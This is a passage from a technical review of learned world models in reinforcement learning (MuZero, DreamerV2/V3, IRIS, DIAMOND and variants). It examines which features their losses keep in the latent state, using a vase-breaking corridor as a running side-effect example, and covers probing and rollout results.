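In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, even the guided search improved on the policy network much less than a search with the true dynamics did. Random continuations take the model into unfamiliar states, so this set-up probably understates what the complete agent can do. However, the searches with the true dynamics had the same handicap, so it does not explain the gap.

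A good prior helps any search spend less time on poor moves, and this benefit should shrink as the number of simulations grows. The prior's advantage did shrink when the search used the true dynamics. With the learned model, the advantage was larger and did not shrink quickly, except in Breakout. He et al. suspected that the prior was also keeping the search where the model was accurate. To check this, they measured the value prediction error along the trajectories that the search simulated in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. The errors were smaller with the prior than without it. MuZero trains the prior to imitate the behaviour policy, so the prior favours the actions on which the model has been trained most.

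The same mechanism can keep the search from ever trying a harmless alternative. Suppose the agent in the vase corridor now gives the straight step a prior of 0.99 and the careful step 0.01. The two steps are worth the same, so if the search also estimates their values as equal, the prior term decides between them. The search keeps choosing the straight step until 0.99/(1 + n) falls below 0.01, where n is the number of times it has chosen that step. This happens at n = 99. With 50 simulations per move, the search would never try the careful step, so it couldn't compare what the two steps do to the vase even if the model predicted both perfectly. MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root during training, which would make the search try the careful step more often.

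### From reward to unrewarded features

MuZero's reward predictions get worse for unfamiliar actions, even though its loss directly trains it to predict reward. The loss does not train it to predict the condition of a vase, so there is no reason to expect its predictions about the vase to be reliable for those actions.

But He and colleagues measured only rewards and did not decode or probe the unrolled latent states. A model might correctly predict where every object will go and still predict the wrong reward. The vase could also be easier to predict than the reward, since its condition may depend on a single action, while the total reward over eight steps can depend on all eight.

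Guei and colleagues found larger decoding errors for games from early in training. This is weak evidence that predictions of visible detail also get worse away from the agent's usual path, because those games contain unfamiliar scenes as well as unfamiliar actions, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the actions.

Researchers could use the method of He and colleagues to test side effects directly in an environment that has them. For every action sequence, they would compare the vase's true condition with the condition a probe reads from the unrolled latent state, then check whether the probe's errors rise as the sequences become less likely. They would need to fit the probe on unrolled states from both common and rare sequences.

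It also matters which action the agent rarely takes. If it usually steps straight, its data contain many broken vases but few examples of the careful step that leaves the vase standing. An agent that usually takes the careful step has seen few vases break, so it may not foresee the damage when something leads it to step straight.

### High scores without much planning

A trained MuZero often performs almost as well without search, so an agent's score doesn't reliably show whether its model can compare alternatives. Hamrick and colleagues found a median score of 90.3% for agents that search only during training, but results varied widely between environments.

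| Environment | Score without search at test time (random policy = 0, full MuZero = 100) |
|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 32.6 |
| Go, 9 × 9 board | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 87.7 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (running) | 94.8 |
| Minipacman (a small version of Ms. Pacman) | 96.8 |
| Hero (an Atari game set in a mine) | 100.3 |

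Of the environments that Hamrick and colleagues tested, only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time. In most of the others, an agent can score well while rarely needing an accurate prediction for an action it would not take. In the environments that He and colleagues tested, search did substantially better than the policy network throughout training, so the value of search depends on the task and perhaps on how far training has progressed.

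A better model would not have helped these agents much either. Giving the search the true dynamics in place of the learned model produced a median improvement of only about 2 percentage points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with a large search, but the true simulator also gives the search information that the agent cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and does not use the policy prior. The agent then took the action with the highest value found. Performance dropped sharply, even with the true dynamics. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five steps of this search try each action once, and the result was substantially worse than following the policy network. With the true dynamics, the search's only learned part is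 the value network, so the researchers suggest that the value network's errors tend to be large for actions the policy rarely takes.

He and colleagues found errors in the model after removing the value network. This experiment found errors in the value network with the model removed, so both parts of MuZero's planning are less reliable away from the agent's usual behaviour. A designer who later added a penalty for broken vases would face both problems, because the search would need accurate predictions for the careful step and an accurate estimate of the reward that follows it.

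If the learned model contributes so little to choosing actions, its main benefit may be to give the agent a more powerful way of representing policies and values, as He and colleagues speculate. They suggest that the prior keeps any planning cautious. Results from Anand and colleagues on the Procgen games fit this. A version of MuZero with no model reached an average normalised score of 0.36 on unfamiliar levels. Training it to predict five steps ahead, without using those predictions to plan, raised the score to 0.45, and full MuZero reached 0.50. Nearly two thirds of the gain thus came from learning the model and the rest from planning with it.

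### Do richer losses generalise better?

He et al. suggest that losses that train the model to predict more may improve generalisation when data are limited, but they did not test any such losses. Anand et al. had already compared three self-supervised additions to MuZero's loss on Procgen. The targets for all three come from observations, not rewards.

| Added loss | What it trains the model to do | Score on unfamiliar levels |
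|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction | Reproduce future images | 0.57 |
| Contrastive | Distinguish a frame that could follow from the present one from an unrelated frame | 0.63 |
| Self-predictive | Predict the latent states that a separate copy of the network will compute later | 0.64 |

All three helped, but the benefit depended on varied training data. Self-supervision hardly improved the score with ten training levels but made a large difference with 100 or more.

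A higher score need not mean that the latent state keeps more irrelevant detail. Of the three losses, only reconstruction directly penalises a model for omitting the vase, and it helped least. The self-predictive loss compares latent states with other latent states, so if the encoder omits the vase, the target omits it too, and the model can still predict the target perfectly. A contrastive loss favours encoding the vase if that helps to distinguish the right frame from the wrong one, but other differences between the frames may be enough.

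Hamrick and colleagues found a case where reconstruction clearly improved the model's predictions. On Acrobot, a MuZero agent that used search only to compute its training targets, and never to choose actions, earned almost no reward. With an added reconstruction loss, it earned some. The researchers infer that without that loss, the model was so inaccurate that its errors compounded during the search. The loss also sped up early learning in most environments.

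New reward functions are a harder test because a feature that never affected reward before may start to. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, then tested them on tasks with different rewards. With no further training, plain MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time after learning 10 tasks and 17.7% after learning 45. Adding the reconstruction loss, which had helped on new game levels, made almost no difference, with success rates of 25.0% and 18.5%.

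This is only indirect evidence about what the models had left out, because an agent that does not know the new reward can fail even if it represents every object in the scene. With further training on the new tasks, the pretrained agents learned faster than agents starting from scratch, which is some evidence that they had useful knowledge. Reconstruction again did not reduce the total shortfall in success over this extra training.

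Anand and colleagues offer several reasons for the weak transfer. The training data come from an agent pursuing the old tasks, so they may not cover what the new tasks require. A model trained on task rewards may also give too much weight to features that mattered for those tasks. Finally, the agent has to work out the new reward from only 15 frames of history. The first two reasons also apply to side effects. Changing the loss could address the second but not the first, because even a model that reconstructs every image perfectly learns only from the images its policy leads it to see.

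### Models trained to tell actions apart

Research on robots and simulated control has found similar weaknesses in other world models. In model predictive control, a planner uses a model to compare many action sequences, carries out the start of the best one and then plans again. *AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models usually learn only from what really happened, while the planner has to compare alternatives from the same state. The paper reports that ranking its models by ordinary prediction error did not match their ranking by task success. Ranking them by how well they chose among the planner's most promising candidates matched it more closely.

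*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tests whether a model can match an outcome to the action that caused it. It uses 10,000 single steps per environment from the training data of two frozen world models. For each step, it searches nearby actions for one whose predicted outcome is closer to the observed outcome than the prediction for the true action. In some cases, such an action existed but would physically have produced a different outcome. Because the steps came from the training data, unfamiliar situations cannot be the only cause of these errors.

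Planning can make such errors worse. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that an optimiser repeatedly evaluates the sequences that look best, and some of these look good only because the model is wrong about them. The plan may therefore score better in the model than any sequence in the data but fail in the environment. MuZero's policy prior limits this danger by keeping the search near familiar actions. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) applies a related idea to another family of planning agents, in which the planner gathers data that do not match the learned policy and the agent persistently overestimates values. It constrains the policy to stay closer to the data, so the agent has to evaluate fewer unfamiliar actions.

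Training on alternative actions addresses the problem more directly. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) compares robot navigation models trained with and without action sequences other than the recorded one. For the smaller model, going from one sequence to two raised one measure of accuracy from 43.96% to 89.36%, and using up to 16 did not raise it further. The larger model improved from 32.97% to 60.36% with two sequences and to 62.88% with four.

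Qiu and colleagues instead add a loss that requires a second network to recover the action from the predicted change in latent state. In the vase corridor, this loss would rule out the smallest value-equivalent model, which has five latent states. That model treats the straight and the careful step from square 3 as the same, so the second network could not tell which step the agent had taken. A model trained with the extra loss would have to make different predictions for the two steps. It could do this by recording that the vase is broken, but it could satisfy the loss equally well by recording only that the step was straight, and it could drop that record one step later.

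## Dreamer: what an image-reconstruction loss keeps

MuZero's loss is the same whether or not the model records the vase, but Dreamer's reconstruction term penalises a model that leaves out a vase visible in the image. The size of the penalty depends on how the vase looks, regardless of whether anyone cares about it.

### From one image to the next

The world model has the same basic design in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues call it a recurrent state-space model. At each moment t it computes

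memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
prior: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The memory h is the deterministic part of the latent state. The model updates it from the previous memory, the previous stochastic state z and the agent's latest action a. From the updated memory alone, the model predicts a distribution for the new stochastic state, called the prior. Once the image xₜ arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to produce a second distribution for the same state, called the posterior. The decoder and the networks that predict reward and continuation all take hₜ and a sample zₜ from the posterior as input. When the actor trains inside the model there are no images, so the model samples zₜ from the prior instead.

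DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), has a stochastic state made of 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each. Each variable can hold at most 5 bits, so the state can take in at most 160 bits from one image, while recording whether a vase is broken needs only one.

The decoder works from a latent state that has already taken in the image it has to reproduce. Reconstruction therefore trains the model to record the vase but not to predict what will happen to it. Prediction depends on the KL term, which measures how far the posterior q is from the prior p:

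KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

Suppose the prior gives "intact" and "broken" a probability of 0.5 each, and the image then shows an intact vase. The KL term is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats. If the prior had given "intact" a probability of 0.9, the term would be 0.11 nats.

Reducing this term improves the prior's predictions, but it also discourages the encoder from recording anything the prior cannot predict. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 both give more weight to the first effect. DreamerV2 applies 80% of the term's weight to the prior and 20% to the posterior. DreamerV3 splits the term into L_dyn, which trains the prior's predictions, and L_rep, which acts on the encoder and has a tenth of L_dyn's weight.

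In the corridor, the memory after a straight step from square 3 contains the action and the vase's earlier condition. A model that has learned that this step breaks the vase gives "broken" a high probability before the next image arrives. The KL term penalizes a model that predicts an intact vase. This penalty doesn't depend on how many pixels the vase covers, but the vase's size does affect whether the encoder records it.

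### Stopping the image or reward gradients

To test which parts of the loss shape DreamerV2's latent state, Hafner and colleagues stopped one set of gradients at a time. With the reward gradients stopped, for example, the reward network still learns to predict rewards from the latent state, but its errors do not change the encoder or the memory. They trained each variant on 55 Atari games, using a slightly earlier version of the agent.

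| Version of DreamerV2 | Median score (random play = 0, human gamer = 1) | Average fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 | Games improved / worsened / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.64 | 0.25 | |
| Reward gradients stopped | 1.68 | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image gradients stopped | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

DreamerV2 barely learned to play without image gradients, but it played about as well without reward gradients as with both. Hafner and colleagues conclude that it learns general representations from images alone. Removing reward gradients did lower the mean score across games from 11.33 to 6.18 times the human gamer's score, but they advise against relying on that mean because it is dominated by a few games on which the human gamer did poorly.

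The version without reward gradients is informative about irrelevant features. Rewards still influenced the policy, and therefore which scenes appeared in the training data. The network that predicts the end of an episode also still shaped the latent state. Apart from these two influences, nothing in the world model's training distinguished features that bring reward from features that don't. If the latent state still contained what the agent needed to play well, it must have kept those features because of how they looked and behaved on the screen. It should have kept an irrelevant object that looked and behaved similarly just as well.

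MuZero plays Atari very well without reconstructing images, so DreamerV2's failure without image gradients doesn't show that reward-based training cannot work. MuZero's model is also trained to predict values and policies, whereas value and policy gradients never reach DreamerV2's world model. MuZero also trained on more data, with 20 billion frames compared with 200 million for DreamerV2, according to Hafner and colleagues.

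The DreamerV3 paper repeats the experiment on 14 tasks from several domains, this time stopping either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients. Hafner and colleagues again find that performance depends mainly on reconstruction, whereas earlier algorithms often rely only on rewards and values.

### The price of recording a vase

A simplified calculation shows when the loss favours recording a feature. DreamerV2's decoder treats each pixel value as a Gaussian variable with a variance of 1, so apart from a constant the image loss is

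½ Σ (x − x̂)²

where x is the true value and x̂ the decoded one. Suppose that the vase is equally likely to be intact or broken, and that the two conditions differ by 0.5 in each pixel value they affect. If the latent state omits the vase's condition, the decoder does best by predicting the midpoint. It is then wrong by 0.25 either way, which costs 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.031 nats per value in every frame.

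A vase that covers 4 × 4 pixels in three colour channels affects 48 values, so omitting its condition raises the reconstruction loss by 1.5 nats per frame. A single-pixel vase affects 3 values, and omitting its condition raises the loss by 0.094 nats per frame. Recording the condition adds at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats to the KL term. This increase occurs only once if the memory carries the information forward, because the prior can then predict it. The reduction in reconstruction loss outweighs the increase in the first frame for the large vase and by the eighth for the single-pixel vase.

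To track a light that switches on and off at random, the model has to record its state in every frame. If the light affected 3 image values, recording it would lower the reconstruction loss by 0.094 nats per frame but add an encoding penalty of 0.69 nats, so the model would do better to ignore it. If it affected 48 values, the model would do better to record it in every frame, even if the information were useless.

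The loss hardly depends on how important a feature is. DreamerV2 scores predicted rewards with the same kind of squared error. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the model cannot tell which, it loses 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 nats, the same as for four pixel values of the vase. In this idealised setting, which features the model retains depends on their visible size, contrast and persistence.

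The published settings reduce the penalty for recording information. This table gives the KL term's weight on the encoder, taking into account DreamerV2's 20% share.

| Setting | Weight on the encoder | Cost of recording the vase (nats) | Large vase repays by | Tiny vase repays by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised example | 1 | 0.69 | Frame 1 | Frame 8 |
| DreamerV2, continuous control | 0.2 | 0.14 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
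| DreamerV2, humanoid walking | 0.4 | 0.28 | Frame 1 | Frame 3 |
| DreamerV2, Atari | 0.02 | 0.014 | Frame 1 | Frame 1 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.1 | 0.069 at most | Frame 1 | Frame 1 |

The weights for DreamerV2 differ because researchers used to adjust them to the environment. The DreamerV3 paper explains that complex three-dimensional scenes contain details that control does not require, so they call for a stronger penalty, while a single pixel may matter in games with static backgrounds. DreamerV3 uses one small weight for every environment and combines it with free bits, the floor of 1 nat on the KL losses.

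If everything else in the scene is predictable, the vase's 0.69 nats stay below the 1-nat floor, so recording the vase adds nothing to the loss. In a busier scene, where other unpredictable details already contribute more than 1 nat, recording it adds the full 0.069.

But the floor also applies to L_dyn, where it could weaken the model's predictions. In the corridor, the vase might be the only thing that is hard to predict. A prior that gave "intact" and "broken" equal probability after every step would have a KL of at most 0.69 nats, which is below the floor, so L_dyn would not train it to improve. The encoder would record the broken vase as soon as the image showed it, but the model might never learn that the straight step breaks it. Other prediction errors would probably keep the KL above the floor early in training, and the model could learn the consequence then. DreamerV2 has no such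 floor and would keep penalising the poor prediction.

With weights this low, recording almost any visible feature that persists should reduce the total loss, yet small objects do seem to get lost. In the Atari game Video Pinball, DreamerV2 did worse than the agents it was compared with. Hafner and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the reconstruction loss did too little to encourage a meaningful latent state because the ball, the most important object in the game, occupies only one pixel. Under the Atari weights, recording even this ball could reduce the loss. Specifying its position from scratch among 64 × 64 pixels takes ln 4096 = 8.3 nats, which adds 0.17 to the loss after weighting, while omitting a ball in full contrast adds up to 0.5 per frame. This calculation shows what an ideally trained model would keep, but a real network may never find that solution. If Hafner and colleagues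 are right, the difficulty probably lies in learning, since one pixel contributes very little to the gradient compared with the other 4,095.

The same reasoning applies to Dreamer's inputs that are not images. In Minecraft, the agent receives inventory counts for over 400 items, and DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct them. Only 12 items earn a reward, each once per episode. Many of the others, such as flowers, are probably irrelevant to the task, but the agent can pick them up, so their counts are side-effect features.

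DreamerV3 compresses each count n to ln(n + 1) before computing the squared error. If the agent is equally likely to carry no flowers or one, omitting the count adds 0.06 nats per step to the loss. Recording it adds 0.069 once, so recording gives the lower total loss by the second step. If the agent is equally likely to carry 10 flowers or 11, omitting the count adds only 0.0009 nats per step, and recording it takes about 74 steps to give the lower total. Probing for the number of flowers would be a simple way to test whether DreamerV3 retains features that do not affect reward.

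### Background videos

A background video is large and constantly changing, but useless for the task. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested its effect on the original Dreamer in Cheetah Run, where a simulated two-legged body has to run fast. They trained world models with half, one and two times the usual number of parameters on simple and complex backgrounds.

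Model size made little difference with the simple background, so even the smallest model had room for everything the task required. Performance was much worse with the complex background but improved with each increase in size. The task-relevant information was the same in both versions. Fu and colleagues conclude that the background took up most of the model's capacity.

When videos of driving cars played behind the simulated body that Dreamer controlled, its decoded images reproduced much of the background but lost the body's outline. In ManyWorld, a simpler environment where the agent moves a blue block to a red goal, Dreamer often reconstructed a yellow distractor in place of the blue block.

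The pixel calculation explains why Dreamer reconstructs the background at the body's expense. With invented sizes, a background of 10,000 values that are each wrong by 0.25 adds 312 nats per frame to the loss, while a limb of 200 values with the same error adds 6. Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) give the same explanation in *DreamerPro*. The reconstruction loss weights all pixels equally, so Dreamer tends to use its capacity on whatever covers the largest area. They compared Dreamer with DreamerPro, their variant without reconstruction, on these tasks, which are scored from 0 to 1,000.

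| Task | Dreamer, plain background | Dreamer, video background | DreamerPro, plain background | DreamerPro, video background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 840 | 30 | 897 | 349 |
| Cup Catch | 967 | 88 | 961 | 493 |
| Finger Spin | 559 | 10 | 811 | 826 |
| Reacher Easy | 721 | 82 | 873 | 641 |
| Walker Run | 737 | 35 | 784 | 394 |

Dreamer failed even though Deng and colleagues raised the weight of the reward loss to 1,000 for all agents in the video setting. Limited capacity may not be the only cause, because they tested the agents on videos not used in training. An encoder with enough capacity for the training videos might still produce poor latent states for new ones.

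Fu and colleagues write that reconstruction captures too much and reward prediction captures too little. In their example of the latter, a humanoid is rewarded for moving forward. The agent can predict the reward from the humanoid's centre of mass alone, but may need the pose of the whole body to choose good actions. Reward prediction can thus miss unrewarded but useful features, which fits DreamerV2's collapse without image gradients.

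Capturing "too much" helps an agent foresee side effects only while its model has capacity for the extra detail. Dreamer records a vase in a bare corridor, but its model could leave out the vase, along with parts of the agent's own body, when a video plays in the background.

### Separate models for the task and the rest

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to train two world models side by side. A task model has a latent state s⁺ and learns to predict reward. A distractor model has a latent state s⁻, and training penalises it if a network can predict reward from that state. Each model decodes its own image, and a learned mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, combines them:

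x̂ = M · x̂⁺ + (1 − M) · x̂⁻

The distractor model is also trained to reconstruct the whole image by itself, which prevents the task model from doing all the reconstruction. The policy uses only s⁺.

This method outperformed Dreamer in ManyWorld, in the control tasks with background videos and in six Atari games that are difficult for model-based agents. The task model's images showed the body without the background. In the tank game Robotank, they emphasised the crosshair and radar and left out textures.

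An ordinary background belongs in the distractor model, but a vase that the agent can break fits neither model well. The vase earns no reward, so training does little to make the task model keep it. The distractor model receives the agent's actions and could in principle learn that a straight step on square 3 breaks the vase. To do so, it would need its own record of the agent's position, because the position would normally be in s⁺ and the method assumes that s⁻ evolves without any information from s⁺. That record would be penalized because it helps to predict reward. A record of the vase's condition could be penalized too, since in the corridor a broken vase usually means that the goal is near.

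Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of separate dynamics may be too strong. They expect features that interact strongly with the task, for instance through collisions, to end up in the task model because they are highly relevant. A vase that breaks without slowing the agent down is an exception, because it interacts with the agent but does not affect the reward.

They also discuss losses that predict the agent's action from successive latent states. They point out that when an arm pushes an object, such a loss easily captures the arm, but capturing the object too is difficult without reconstruction. This is another reason to doubt that a loss like the one Qiu and colleagues use would be enough to keep information about a vase in the latent state.

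### Dreamer without reconstruction

DreamerPro, MuDreamer and two more recent variants, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, remove the image loss. They need another training signal, and its form determines which features training encourages them to keep.

DreamerPro groups observations around a set of learned reference vectors and trains the latent state to predict the current observation's group. Deng and colleagues say this means the world model doesn't have to model complex visual details. The latent state keeps the vase only if it helps to assign images to groups, and the groups come from a learned encoder that could discard it.

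Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the two recent variants and compare them with DreamerV3. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's next output from the history of latent states and actions. R2-Dreamer instead matches a linear projection of the current latent state to the encoder's current output. Both could satisfy a simple matching loss by producing the same vector for every image, so they add redundancy reduction. In its standard form, this minimises

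Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between entry i of one vector and entry j of the other across many examples. The first sum requires matching entries to vary together, and the second discourages different entries from carrying the same information.

Correlation does not depend on scale, so this loss removes the direct advantage that large objects have in reconstruction. An entry could represent the condition of a one-pixel vase just as well as a moving background, but nothing requires the encoder to represent the vase rather than some other feature that varies. NE-Dreamer's loss should favour features that the model can predict from past states and actions. A vase's condition is easier to predict than an unfamiliar video, because it changes only when the agent breaks the vase. R2-Dreamer's loss does not favour predictable features in this way, because its target comes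 from the current image.

These are inferences from the losses. Keller and colleagues measured how well agents performed with each model, which does not show what information the models dropped. They trained agents to explore using rewards for curiosity, novelty or control, and did not use the task's reward to train the world model. They then trained new policies for specific tasks inside these models, and tested those policies before the agents gathered any data for the tasks.

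DreamerV3 generally did better than the two variants, both in 25 control tasks with body measurements as input and in Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-style game, with images as input. In the control tasks, many exploration methods matched an agent trained on the task itself, while the best method in Craftax reached 51% of such an agent's performance. However, R2-Dreamer could transfer well from standing to walking and running when it received body measurements, and both variants did better than DreamerV3 in Craftax when the agent explored by trying to control its surroundings. Keller and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of reconstruction, because the models also differ in their additional networks and loss weights.

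The experiment is still evidence that Dreamer can retain features before they affect any task reward, because a policy trained later could use them. But the features that matter in these tasks, such as a body's posture or a resource in Craftax, are central to the environment and often the target of exploration, so success with them is weaker evidence that Dreamer would retain an object at the edge of the scene.

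### Reading the latent state directly

Neither the DreamerV2 nor the DreamerV3 paper probes the latent state for particular objects. Both evaluate the world model mainly by the agent's scores, though the DreamerV3 paper also shows videos predicted by the model. The model receives five images from a maze, a four-legged robot task or Minecraft, then predicts the next 45 from the actions alone. Because the decoder is part of the agent, these videos avoid the main problem with Guei and colleagues' MuZero images. But a few examples don't measure how often the model predicts a given object correctly.

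Fu and colleagues checked their distractor model with something like a probe for reward. Throughout training, a network given s⁻ predicted rewards about as badly as always guessing the average, while the task model's predictions stayed close to the best possible score. This confirms that the method kept reward information out of s⁻, but it doesn't show which objects s⁻ still represented.

Researchers have since read objects directly from DreamerV3's latent state in Pong, and others have probed agents for the content of background videos. Dreamer's design would let an experimenter probe for the vase twice after a straight step from square 3, first in the memory hₜ before the model receives the next image, and then in the complete latent state once it has the image. If only the second probe found a broken vase, the model would have recorded the damage without predicting it.

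## World models of Pong and Breakout: readable objects, unreliable rollouts

A world model can record an object's position in the present frame and still be wrong about where the object will be next. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed latent states computed from real frames of Pong and Breakout. The probes could read the ball's position accurately in Pong and less accurately in Breakout. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu et al., 2026) let world models of Pong run on their own predictions, and in these rollouts the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason.

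### What the probes could read

Zhang studied two agents, IRIS and DIAMOND, which, like Dreamer, train their policies on trajectories from a world model. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022), compresses each image into a few discrete symbols called tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens of the next image. Zhang's experiments used 16 tokens per image and a vocabulary of 512, so IRIS could keep at most 16 × 9 = 144 bits of each image. DIAMOND, introduced in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024), skips this compression and uses a diffusion model, which produces the next image by starting from random noise and removing it in a few steps.

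Reward has little influence on what these models record. IRIS learns its tokens only by reproducing images, although its transformer also predicts rewards. DIAMOND predicts rewards with a separate network, so reward affects its image model only through the policy that collects the data.

Zhang took the true positions and scores from the game console's memory and fitted linear probes and small neural network probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the R² for Breakout at the best layer.

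| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Baseline: raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Baseline: random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
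| Baseline: shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

In Pong, linear probes for the ball's position reached 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because its screen has fewer objects and no bricks.

The nonlinear probes improved the best scores by at most 0.10, so Zhang concludes that both models represent the game approximately linearly. But in one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an R² of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.91. Using only a linear probe there would have led to the wrong conclusion that the layer did not represent the ball's position.

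The baselines are less informative than they look. A negative R² means the probe did worse than guessing the average, which can happen when a probe has too many inputs for the number of examples. Each image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, more than the number of frames. The ball is visible in the pixels, so the negative scores for raw pixels show only that this probe couldn't extract the ball's position from so few frames.

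The random model's results are harder to explain. Probes of it do about equally badly on all four variables, including the paddle and the game score, which the same kind of probe reads almost perfectly from raw pixels. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), which supplied the labels for the positions in memory, however, found that an untrained convolutional network was a strong baseline in Atari games. Zhang's random model therefore probably doesn't measure how much information an untrained network would pass on, which is the most important comparison for a feature that does not affect reward.

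### The score as a nearly irrelevant feature

The ball and the paddles earn no reward themselves, but they are useful because they affect who wins the next point. Of the variables Zhang probed, only the score in Breakout comes close to being irrelevant to reward, since the bricks give much the same information.

The probes were most accurate for the score and least accurate for the ball. For the ball's vertical position, R² was 0.58, so the probe's typical error was √0.42 = 65% of the position's standard deviation. In these two models, readability seems to depend on how large and steady a feature is on the screen, as the pixel-loss argument for Dreamer implies, rather than on how much the feature matters for winning.

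But a probe for the score may be relying on information about the bricks. Each brick is worth a fixed number of points depending on its row, so until the player clears the wall, the gaps in it determine the score. A probe could therefore predict the score perfectly from a latent state that encoded every brick but not the digits. An experimenter could test for this by editing only the digits in real frames and checking whether the probe's output changes.

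### Shifting the latent state

Zhang also intervened on IRIS in Breakout, replacing a hidden state h in layer 5 of the transformer with

h′ = h + αŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and α sets the size of the shift. Zhang then measured the KL divergence between the predicted next tokens before and after the shift. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for every variable. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the directions that the probes found.

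The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Most large changes to a hidden state will disturb a network's output, and larger ones will usually disturb it more. Zhang reports no comparison with equally large shifts in random directions. The measurements also show only that the predictions changed, not that the predicted ball moved to where the edit should have put it.

Shifting along the ball's direction also had little effect. At α = 40, it produced a divergence of 0.002 nats, about the same as changing a probability from 50% to 53%. Shifting along the paddle's direction produced 0.033 nats, equivalent to a change from 50% to 63%. Zhang infers that the model relies more on the paddle, but the ball edit may never have produced a state that IRIS treats as having the ball somewhere else. Decoding the predicted frame would settle this. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along a single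 direction is a coarse method.

In a further test, Zhang replaced the tokens one at a time. Replacing the token that covered the score and part of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. We can't tell from this whether the digits or the bricks were responsible.

### Letting the models run

All these probes read latent states computed just after the model received a real image. When a world model runs forward, it uses its own predictions instead.

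Under favourable conditions, the predictions can be very good. Micheli and colleagues gave IRIS the first two frames of a recorded Pong game and the actions the player then took. IRIS reproduced the rest of the sequence, including the change on the scoreboard after a point, and they call the result "pixel perfect".

Alonso and colleagues found more errors in Breakout. They trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same 100,000 frames of expert play and compared what each model generated. In IRIS's frames, the bricks and the score changed inconsistently from one moment to the next. DIAMOND's frames had no such inconsistencies, and its score reliably rose by 7 when a red brick broke.

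The two models handled the score, a nearly irrelevant feature, differently. The score was perfectly readable in Zhang's copy of IRIS, but the copy trained by Alonso and colleagues couldn't keep it consistent. DIAMOND predicted how the agent's actions would change the score, even though its image model was never trained on reward. This is encouraging for side-effect features, but the digits are large, they change by a simple rule, and the evidence consists of selected sequences from a model trained on expert play.

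In a harder test, Lu and colleagues trained five agents (DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM) on Pong, each with 100,000 steps of real experience. TWISTER and STORM resemble Dreamer but use transformers to predict latent states, while Simulus predicts image tokens, as IRIS does. The researchers then froze the world models and connected each to the same controller, a policy that someone else had trained in the real game. The controller chose an action from each generated frame, and the world model generated the next frame, for up to 512 steps.

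Every model made mistakes, but they became visible only when a different policy chose the actions, because rollouts under the agents' own policies had looked consistent.

Lu and colleagues then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual learning method, and tested it in the real game. Returns in Pong range from −21, for losing every point, to 21. The researchers repeated this test for four of the agents on all 26 games of Atari100K, a benchmark that limits agents to about two hours of play.

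| World model | Example of a failure in Pong | Return of the original agent | Return of the new policy | Atari100K games in which the new policy scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | Player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 | Not tested |
| TWISTER | Ball and paddle interact wrongly | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | Ball reverses direction | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
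| STORM | Actions do not have the right effect | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

The examples show typical failures but not how often each occurred. The same failure can appear in several models. Lu and colleagues trained only one copy of each original agent, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

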